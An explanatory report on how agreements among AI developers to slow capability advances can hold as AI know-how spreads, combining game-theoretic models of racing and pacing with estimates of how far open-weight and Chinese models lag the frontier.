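# Keeping an agreement not to race in AI as the technology spreads

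## What an agreement not to race is, and why newcomers threaten it

A non-racing agreement is a promise among AI developers to limit how fast they advance the capabilities of their systems, on condition that the others do the same. Its purpose is to allow more time for safety research, security work and government oversight. Such a promise is easiest to make while few developers could break it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the heads of four such developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind) endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, who had started the exchange, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI (Amodei, 2026). Each new actor is another company or country that could undermine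 the agreement, and most of them have not promised to limit their pace.

A leader is a developer at or near the most advanced level. A newcomer is a developer outside the agreement that has become, or soon will be, able to compete with the leaders. Because the definition depends on ability, an old and rich company that catches up late also counts. Diffusion, the spread of the knowledge, models and tools needed to build advanced AI, produces newcomers.

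Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as Amodei (2026) put it in the original September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models pacing with a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed, slower than the developers' top speed. In the model, developers at or below the threshold run no risk of disaster, so pacing means advancing along it as it rises. Developers who have already overshot the threshold have to wait for it to catch up, which is dangerous because capabilities above it continue to produce risk during a pause.

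### The temptation to race

In this example, two firms each choose once whether to pace or race. The payoffs below are invented, and Firm A's comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2 when each could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a name Axios applied to the AI industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026). In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. They described the same problem, with each company and each country under pressure not to slow down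 alone.

A promise alone has no effect here because it doesn't change the payoffs. If A believes B's promise to pace, A does best by racing, for a payoff of 4. If A doesn't believe it, A races to avoid a payoff of 1.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five things that help AI companies cooperate. Four of them concern the size of payoffs in this table: a large shared gain from mutual restraint (the 3s), a small loss for a company that shows restraint alone (the 1), a small gain from exploiting another's restraint (the 4), and a large shared loss when nobody holds back (the 2s). The fifth is trust. They acknowledge that the 4 assumes a lasting advantage from arriving first. Often there is none, because a company that comes second can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market that is better understood. As the technology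 spreads and becomes easier to copy, a leader therefore gains less by breaking the agreement, but more developers are able to break it.

This may not be a prisoner's dilemma at all, because a firm that races alone also exposes itself to any disaster it causes. If that risk lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each firm does best to pace if the other paces and to race if the other races, so they need only assurance that the other will pace. If a mutual race is also so dangerous that it is worth only 0.5 to each, pacing is better whatever the other firm does. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three cases in a much richer model, depending on the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable when it is high.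 Part of the disagreement over whether developers can restrain themselves is therefore about how dangerous the technology is and how much of the danger the firms expect to bear themselves.

Even with the original numbers, repetition can rescue the promise. Let the firms play the same round again and again, and let each of them pace until the other races, then race forever after. Measured against the 2 that racing always yields, pacing brings 1 extra in every round, while a breach brings 2 extra once and nothing afterwards. Write $\delta$ for the discount factor, which is how much a payoff one round from now is worth today, between 0 and 1. Keeping the agreement pays if

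$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 2, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Patient firms can therefore keep pacing without anyone forcing them to. Racing forever is also stable in the repeated game, so repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. This argument needs an open-ended future, though. If both firms know which round is the last, neither has a reason to pace in it. Pacing in the round before then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the firms race from the start.

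Whether AI development has a last round is an open question. Askell and colleagues think it is speculative that there is a definite finish line, past which one developer has won, and that a perpetual race to stay ahead is a real possibility. An agreement has much better prospects in a perpetual race. If one breakthrough decides the race, the single-round table applies.

### What makes a promise credible

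A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because whoever made it would gain nothing by breaking it or could not break it. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling points out that textbooks count the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right is useful to anyone who needs to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody deals with a party they cannot hold to its word. Credible commitments are necessary whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat.

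An agreement not to race can hold because each party expects future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating now, as in a repeated game. In Schelling's account, many agreements hold only for this reason, which makes them self-enforcing. If the parties expect too few future dealings, they can create more by dividing the present one into smaller steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each will be tempted to let the other give first and then keep their own money. If they take turns giving small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Developers could divide a slowdown in the same way, each matching the other's short delay with one of its own.

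A party can also bind itself through what Schelling describes as a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. He mentions two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to do so. A developer could do something similar by selling the computing capacity it would need for a race. A milder version is to publicly stake its reputation on keeping the agreement, though that works only if the public can find out whether it did.

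The remaining source is a third party that punishes a breach, such as a court, a regulator, or anyone holding a deposit. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets $5,000 with an outsider that he will pay no more than $16,000. The bet binds him unless the seller finds the outsider and pays a modest sum to have it cancelled. An agreement under government supervision has the same weakness, since developers who all want to be released can lobby the supervisor together.

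Slantchev's lecture notes on deterrence, *National Security Strategy* (2014), divide the methods a little differently, into reducing one's freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Manipulating risk means raising the chance of a shared disaster until the other side gives way, so it is a poor fit for an agreement whose purpose is to lower that chance.

For an agreement not to race, all this comes down to five requirements.

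1. The others can see a breach. A developer's internal systems may be well ahead of the ones it sells, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this gap stays hidden, the more attractive cheating becomes, because the cheat builds a bigger lead before anyone responds. The table gives the same result. If a cheat collects 4 for $L$ rounds before the other firm reacts, pacing holds only if $\delta^L \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. The discount factor must then be at least 0.5 for one round, 0.71 for two and 0.84 for four. Schelling's advice for such cases is to write the bargain around something observable, even if it is not the thing the parties care about. Amodei's September proposal takes another route and puts embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, inside each developer.

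2. A breach does not pay, once the cheat has counted the penalties, the lost future cooperation and its own share of any disaster.

3. The others would really carry out the penalty. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, the reason for carrying it out is gone. In the table, answering a race with a race is credible enough, since 2 beats 1. Racing forever is less so: both firms would rather forgive and go back to 3, and a cheat who foresees forgiveness has little to fear. Vague limits make matters worse, because then both sides have an interest in deciding that nobody crossed the line. And if a mutual race is worse than being left behind, the threat to race in reply is empty.

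4. The terms reach everyone able to race. Each such developer has either signed or lacks the means to go ahead, whether that is chips, money or a licence.

5. The parties can change the terms as the technology and the membership change. A cap on computing power, say, loses its grip as developers learn to do more with less.

The last requirement, that members can revise the agreement, conflicts with some of the others. A commitment is convincing when nobody can undo it, and Schelling warns that every visible loophole makes a threat less believable. If members can easily revise an agreement, they can also easily remove its limits. The obvious compromise is to fix the procedure for revision in advance and leave the limits themselves adjustable. But a promise between two leaders is also weak because each can release the other. If a newcomer appears and both leaders want out, nobody can hold them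 to the promise unless a third party has a say.

### Three ways diffusion does harm

As more developers become capable of racing, the agreement has to bind more parties, each with its own temptation to race, even if all of them are willing to sign. The number of pairs of firms that must watch each other rises from one with two firms to forty-five with ten. Punishment also becomes harder to target. If one firm out of ten cheats and the rest respond by racing, each retaliating firm harms not only the cheat but also the eight other firms that kept their word, so firms may well prefer to ignore the cheating.

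Outsiders who never signed the agreement also threaten it. They break no promise by racing, so they face no penalty, and they can catch up while the leaders hold back. Some outsiders are easy to identify. When commentators began to speak of an "AI OPEC", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries, Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted no part of one, although Axios had counted Meta employees among the signatories of the July statement. Other outsiders are harder to identify, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and nobody can sign on behalf of everyone who has a copy. Axios reported fears among American developers and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models were pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government.

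An outsider does not necessarily add risk as soon as it enters, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on the most advanced firm, and even in the equilibrium where restraint holds, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. A trailing rival reduces the leader's profits from the start, but it adds risk only once it pushes the frontier further above the safety threshold.

The third kind of harm can come from expecting a newcomer, even if none arrives. Suppose that in each round a newcomer may arrive and end the agreement, after which everyone races and gets 2, regardless of who kept their word. If $p$ is the chance that the agreement survives to the next round, the condition for pacing tightens from $\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$ to $\delta p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. For firms with a discount factor of 0.9, pacing fails once the chance of an arrival exceeds about 44 percent a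 round. If a breach goes unanswered for two rounds, the limit drops to about 21 percent. Two leaders who otherwise trusted each other completely could still abandon the agreement today because each expects it to be worthless soon.

The leaders can respond by admitting the newcomer to the agreement, paying it to hold back, sharing technology or profits with it, excluding it from what it needs to compete, or buying it. Admitting the newcomer adds another party to bind, and paying it may attract more newcomers seeking payment. Antitrust law, the law against agreements and mergers that restrict competition, is relevant to these responses because rivals who together exclude or buy a competitor can leave customers with less choice, whatever their motive. It is also relevant to the agreement itself. Six days after the four executives endorsed a slower pace, paying subscribers sued their companies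 over what the complaint called an illegal deal, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

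## Measurements of how fast AI know-how spreads

How soon the leading developers should expect a newcomer depends on how far behind the next developers are and whether they could pass the leaders or only follow them. Most measurements compare the leaders with developers of open-weight models and developers in China, two groups that overlap.

### How far behind the followers are

The newest general estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best models of any kind comes from the research group Epoch AI, which found an average lag of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag.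 This method favors open-weight models, because Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

The gap averaged 8 points on the index itself, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason step by step before answering. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, so the six-month figure is probably more accurate than the four-month one.

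The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), measured a longer lag for one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly because it used tests that are not public. CAISI assumed that model $i$ solves question $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ the question's difficulty, and then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months older. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked level with models only two months old. On one set of competition mathematics problems it scored 97 percent, against 100 for the newer GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent against 78.

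Developers can train towards public tests, so lags measured with those tests are probably too short. Epoch AI says its own figure may understate the gap for this reason, and also because leaders don't always release their best models, which outsiders then can't include in a comparison.

Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on hacking, and its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a newer estimate for hacking, six to seven months, in October 2026. These figures don't establish that the gap is closing, and Epoch AI's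 general estimate for open-weight models rose slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The gap can almost disappear when measured in scores instead of dates. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the US-China gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. But a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Epoch AI's 8-point difference, for example, is only about 5 percent of GPT-5.5's score of 158.

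Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, compares very differently with American models depending on the test. It beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the announcement, reported much weaker results. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American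 models did so about 20 times.

All of these lags were measured on past models. A follower with an eight-month lag has matched what the leaders had eight months ago, but it may take longer than eight months to match today's best model, because the leaders' latest advance may be harder to reproduce than the one before. AISI adds this caution to its own estimate because in April 2026 two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and closing as the others work out how it did so.

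In Fudenberg and Koh's model, advancing the frontier is what adds risk. A follower that only matches last year's best model doesn't do that, though it can still give more people access to dangerous abilities.

### The falling cost of matching an old model

AI abilities quickly become cheaper to use. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the most advanced models within a year. Prices for hosted models also fall. AISI paid $12.50 per task to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that it solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later, also solved them every time and would have cost $0.28 per task at its developer's advertised price.

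The cost of training a model falls too, because developers find methods that need less computation for the same result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability costs $C_0$ to train today, then after $t$ years it costs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}.$$

A capability that costs $1 billion to train would cost $167 million after one year, about $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three. Far more organisations can pay $28 million than can pay $1 billion, though they would get a model that is two years out of date.

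The calculation holds the price of computing constant, so cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. A developer with a small budget may not get the full sixfold gain, because many new methods save little computation in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains this with an invented example of a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$.

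Individual models can beat the average. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the index with an estimated $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about one-eleventh as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Moonshot may have had help from copying.

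Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

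If an agreement defines its members by the size of their training runs, who it covers depends on the threshold. California's AI law SB 53 applies from $10^{26}$ operations, which could miss some very capable models. Anthropic has recommended $10^{25}$ since June, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. But a lower threshold covers many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028.

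A day after Kaplan's disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. That may be too pessimistic, since Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models but not all, and one reply noted that the most powerful ones could still be above the threshold. But an agreement based on computing power would have to keep lowering its threshold.

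### How the know-how travels

Some AI know-how spreads through publications and through researchers who change employers. News that something is possible is often enough to start others working on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several other developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1.

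Epoch AI doubts that these channels help followers much more than leaders. Leaders read the same papers and hire from the same pool, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime.

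Open weights remove that delay, because anyone who downloads the model has the result of the training run. Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Stealing a closed model's weights would also remove the delay for the thief, but the lag estimates would not reflect this if the thief never released the model.

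Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, works even when the weights stay secret. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during the campaign. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic now shares signs of such campaigns with other developers, a form of joint action that antitrust law also affects.

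The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability the copiers gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By comparison, 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, though, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while its largest copy scored 62.1 and its smallest 33.8. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

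The lag estimates can be used to roughly check that guess. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and everyone gets the improvements at once, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level after $\ln 10 / \ln 6 \approx 1.3$ years, or about 15 months. The measured lag is closer to eight months, and efficiency improves only 3.3 times in that period. Distillation could explain the remaining factor of three, and so could training runs that differ less in size than total spending does.

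Observers disagree about whether distillation explains the strength of the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, and The Decoder, a news site, thought Kimi K3's weak hacking results supported the accusation. The newsletter Interconnects concluded from the model's overall strength that distillation had contributed little, if anything. The hacking results don't resolve the disagreement, since any developer short of computing power might do worst on the newest and hardest tasks. Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company also uses it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back its competitors.

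### What slows the spread

Computing power is the largest obstacle for most followers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The export controls behind this shortage have gaps. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic believes that closing these gaps and stopping distillation could produce an American lead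 of 12 to 24 months.

That would not affect newcomers in countries that can buy chips freely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A company with enough capital could buy or rent some of the rest.

In May, Anthropic wrote that most past gains in AI had come from using more computing power. This seems to conflict with Kaplan's statement in December that algorithms have recently mattered more. Both could be true if finding better algorithms itself takes a great deal of computing power, since developers have to test many ideas at scale. Followers could then use a known method without much computing power, but would struggle to find the next one. If so, a shortage of chips would do more to stop followers from overtaking the leaders than to stop them from copying the leaders'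 methods.

Secrecy slows followers too. Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that publishing measurements of its models "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Keeping a model unreleased slows followers more, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. But secrecy also makes it easier for members of an agreement to cheat unnoticed. Embedded evaluators could ease this conflict if they reported breaches without revealing methods.

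### What restraint does to a lead

Measure a lead in months of progress at full speed. If a rival trails by $g$ months and moves at full speed while the leader moves at a fraction $s$ of it, the gap closes by $1-s$ months every month, and the rival draws level after

$$T = \frac{g}{1-s} \text{ months}.$$

A rival eight months behind catches up in 16 months if the leader slows to half speed, and in eight months if the leader pauses. The other rows use Epoch AI's shortest and longest lags for Chinese models.

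| Rival's lag | Leader pauses | Leader at half speed | Leader at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

This assumes that the rival makes its own progress. A rival that only copies might instead always have what the leader had eight months earlier. If the leader pauses, this copier catches up after eight months and then stops, because it has nothing left to copy. If the leader slows to half speed, the copier never catches up. It stays eight months behind, but the leader now makes only four months' worth of progress in that time, so the lead shrinks by half and stays there.

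Real rivals probably do some of both. Let $a$ be the speed a rival could keep up alone, as a fraction of full speed, and let copying add progress in proportion to the gap. If the gap was steady at eight months while the leader ran at full speed, then a leader that slows to speed $s$, still faster than $a$, keeps a lead of

$$g^* = 8 \cdot \frac{s-a}{1-a} \text{ months}.$$

In this model, a leader can slow down to the speed its rival could reach unaided without ever losing first place. A leader at half speed keeps a lead of about 2.7 months indefinitely over a rival that could reach a quarter of full speed unaided, but a rival that could reach three-quarters of full speed unaided passes that leader after about 22 months.

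The measured lags don't show that speed, because a follower that stays seven months behind could be developing independently at full speed or only copying. Epoch AI's view that followers depend on distillation suggests a low value of $a$, while Interconnects' view of Kimi K3 suggests a higher one. If the low value is right, leaders can slow down for a long time. If the higher one is right, a slowdown that leaves out the Chinese developers can last only perhaps one to three years, and every leader knows this when deciding whether to sign.

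## Models of two leading firms: when restraint holds without an enforcer

Suppose no newcomer is close and two leaders only have to hold each other to a slower pace. The table of invented payoffs for pacing and racing showed that whether they can do this depends on how dangerous a race is. It didn't show how dangerous a race must be for restraint to hold, or how quickly the leaders must notice cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out both from assumptions about profit, risk and speed. Their model has no court, regulator or contract, so each firm slows down only if that is worth more to it than racing.

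### Speed, profit and risk

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment and can change it at any time. Speed 0 is a pause and speed 1 is an all-out race. Firm $i$'s capability, $A_i$, is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. The safety threshold, $X$, rises at a fixed speed $g$, which is also between 0 and 1. (In this section $g$ is that speed, not a lag in months.) The more advanced firm sets the frontier, and the frontier's distance above the threshold is

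$$D = \max(A_1, A_2) - X.$$

While $D$ is zero or less, there is no risk. Above the threshold, a disaster arrives at hazard $\lambda(D)$, which stays level or rises as $D$ grows. The disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm $i$, whose rival is firm $j$, earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = \exp(\alpha A_i - \beta A_j).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and $\beta$ how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume $\alpha > \beta > 0$ and use $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ in their numerical examples. With these values, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's to about 37 percent of its previous level. If both firms gain a unit, each earns about 2.7 times as much. Development costs nothing in the model, so the danger is the only reason to slow down.

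The firms discount future profit at a rate $r$, so a payoff one unit of time away is worth $e^{-r}$ of the same payoff today. At $r = 3$, that is 5 percent.

### The two cutoffs

Start with both firms level on the threshold. If they pace forever, profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and nothing endangers them. If they race forever, profits grow at the full rate $\alpha-\beta$, but the hazard may end them at any time. With a constant hazard $\lambda$ above the threshold, the two futures are worth

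$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \quad \text{and} \quad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

per unit of current profit. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The left-hand side is the risk both firms take by racing, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth they get from it. With $g = 0.5$, the cutoff is 0.5. Racing for one unit of time then leaves both firms' profits 65 percent higher than pacing would, and a 39 percent chance of losing everything cancels that gain, since $1.65 \times 0.61 \approx 1$.

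Below this cutoff, each firm can guarantee itself at least $R$ by racing, whatever its rival does. Since $R$ is then more than $P$, no promise to pace forever can last, which is why low risk makes restraint harder. Both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the poster made a similar point, using payoffs that represent how much each side likes the future it gets. If the chance of doom is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, both sides prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause.

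A second cutoff determines whether the race is stable. Suppose the rival races no matter what, and the firm slightly ahead of it considers slowing to the threshold speed for a while. It gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ and escapes the hazard until its rival overtakes it. If $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)\alpha$, the firm does better by slowing down. The all-out race is then not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1 combines the two cutoffs. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, it gives the following.

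| Hazard above the threshold | Both race forever | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Cannot last |
| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth equally little.

An agreement matters most in the middle range, where both firms prefer pacing but each will race if it expects the other to race. A believable promise can move them from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one.

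Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But when the hazard increases in proportion to $D$, racing can remain an equilibrium even as $g$ approaches 1, because firms that barely exceed the safety threshold create little risk. Patience matters only if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms then give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

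### Why the leader lets the follower catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader usually stays at the threshold while the follower races to catch up. The follower adds no risk while it is behind, so it has no reason to slow down. The leader could keep its lead only by going above the threshold, where it would face the hazard. If it waits, it loses the lead, but the follower then also has a reason to pace itself.

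Whether the leader gains by waiting depends on what the follower does after drawing level. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is on the threshold, 0.1 units ahead, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Racing at once is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's current profit. If the leader waits and the follower races on after drawing level, the leader has to resume racing without its lead and gets 0.340. If the follower paces instead, the paper's formula gives the leader 0.370. The follower's ability to catch up therefore doesn't by itself threaten this agreement, provided that the leader expects the follower to stop at the threshold.

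The same rule discourages a firm from breaking away, because the firm would become a leader with a racing rival behind it and would soon face the same choice between waiting and running the risk.

There is also a distance above the threshold beyond which firms do better to race than to wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and $r = 3$, waiting at distance $D$ above the threshold is worth $0.267 + 0.133e^{-7.5D}$ to firms that are level with each other, while racing is worth 0.364 at any distance. The two are equal at $D \approx 0.042$. Safety would need only 0.085 units of time to catch up from there, but firms even slightly further above the threshold race forever. A pacing agreement therefore has to begin before the firms are far above the threshold.

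### The threat to race forever

The strategies so far ignore the past. If firms remember who broke the agreement, they can threaten to answer any breach by racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 shows that, with this threat, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as mutual racing at every level of capability it will pass through. The result holds for a wide class of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. With the exponential profit function, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so remembering breaches doesn't make pacing possible when the hazard is below 0.5.

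The threat is credible in the sense that once one firm races, the other does best by racing too. The temptation to forgive a breach and return to pacing together remains, because the test for an equilibrium considers only one firm's change of plan at a time. In the example with a hazard of 0.75, the firms would have to forgive quickly, because after 0.085 units of mutual racing neither gains from going back. This point of no return makes the threat more believable, but it also means that a single breach or false alarm can start a race that neither firm wants to end.

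Very patient firms could earn more than they would by pacing if they took turns racing above the threshold while the other waited (Proposition 2). So the firms' most profitable agreement isn't necessarily a safe one.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between a developer's internal models and the ones it sells as a fixed lag $L$. During the lag, a new capability is invisible to the rival and affects neither profit nor risk. A cheat races from the start, while its rival keeps pacing for $L$ and then races too. By then the cheat is ahead by $(1-g)L$, and it keeps that lead for good because no firm can go faster than speed 1.

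With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

$$B(L) = \frac{1-e^{-mL}}{m} + \frac{e^{-mL}}{m+\beta(1-g)}, \qquad m = r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda.$$

The first term is profit while the rival is still pacing, and the second is profit after the rival responds. According to Proposition 4, pacing can last below the upper cutoff only if $B(L) \le P$.

Take $r = 3$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and a hazard of 0.75.

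1. Pacing is worth $P = 1/(3-0.5) = 0.4$.
2. The rate $m$ is $3 - 2 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25$, and $m + \beta(1-g)$ is 2.75.
3. Cheating is therefore worth $B(L) = 0.4444 - 0.0808e^{-2.25L}$.
4. This is at most 0.4 if $e^{-2.25L} \ge 0.55$, so the longest lag is $L^* = -\ln(0.55)/2.25 \approx 0.27$.

At a hazard of 0.6, $m$ is 2.1 and the condition becomes $e^{-2.1L} \ge 0.832$, so $L$ can be at most about 0.09. Cutting the hazard by a fifth cuts the longest permissible lag by two thirds. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

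| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm loses by racing alone even if its rival never responds, so no monitoring is necessary.

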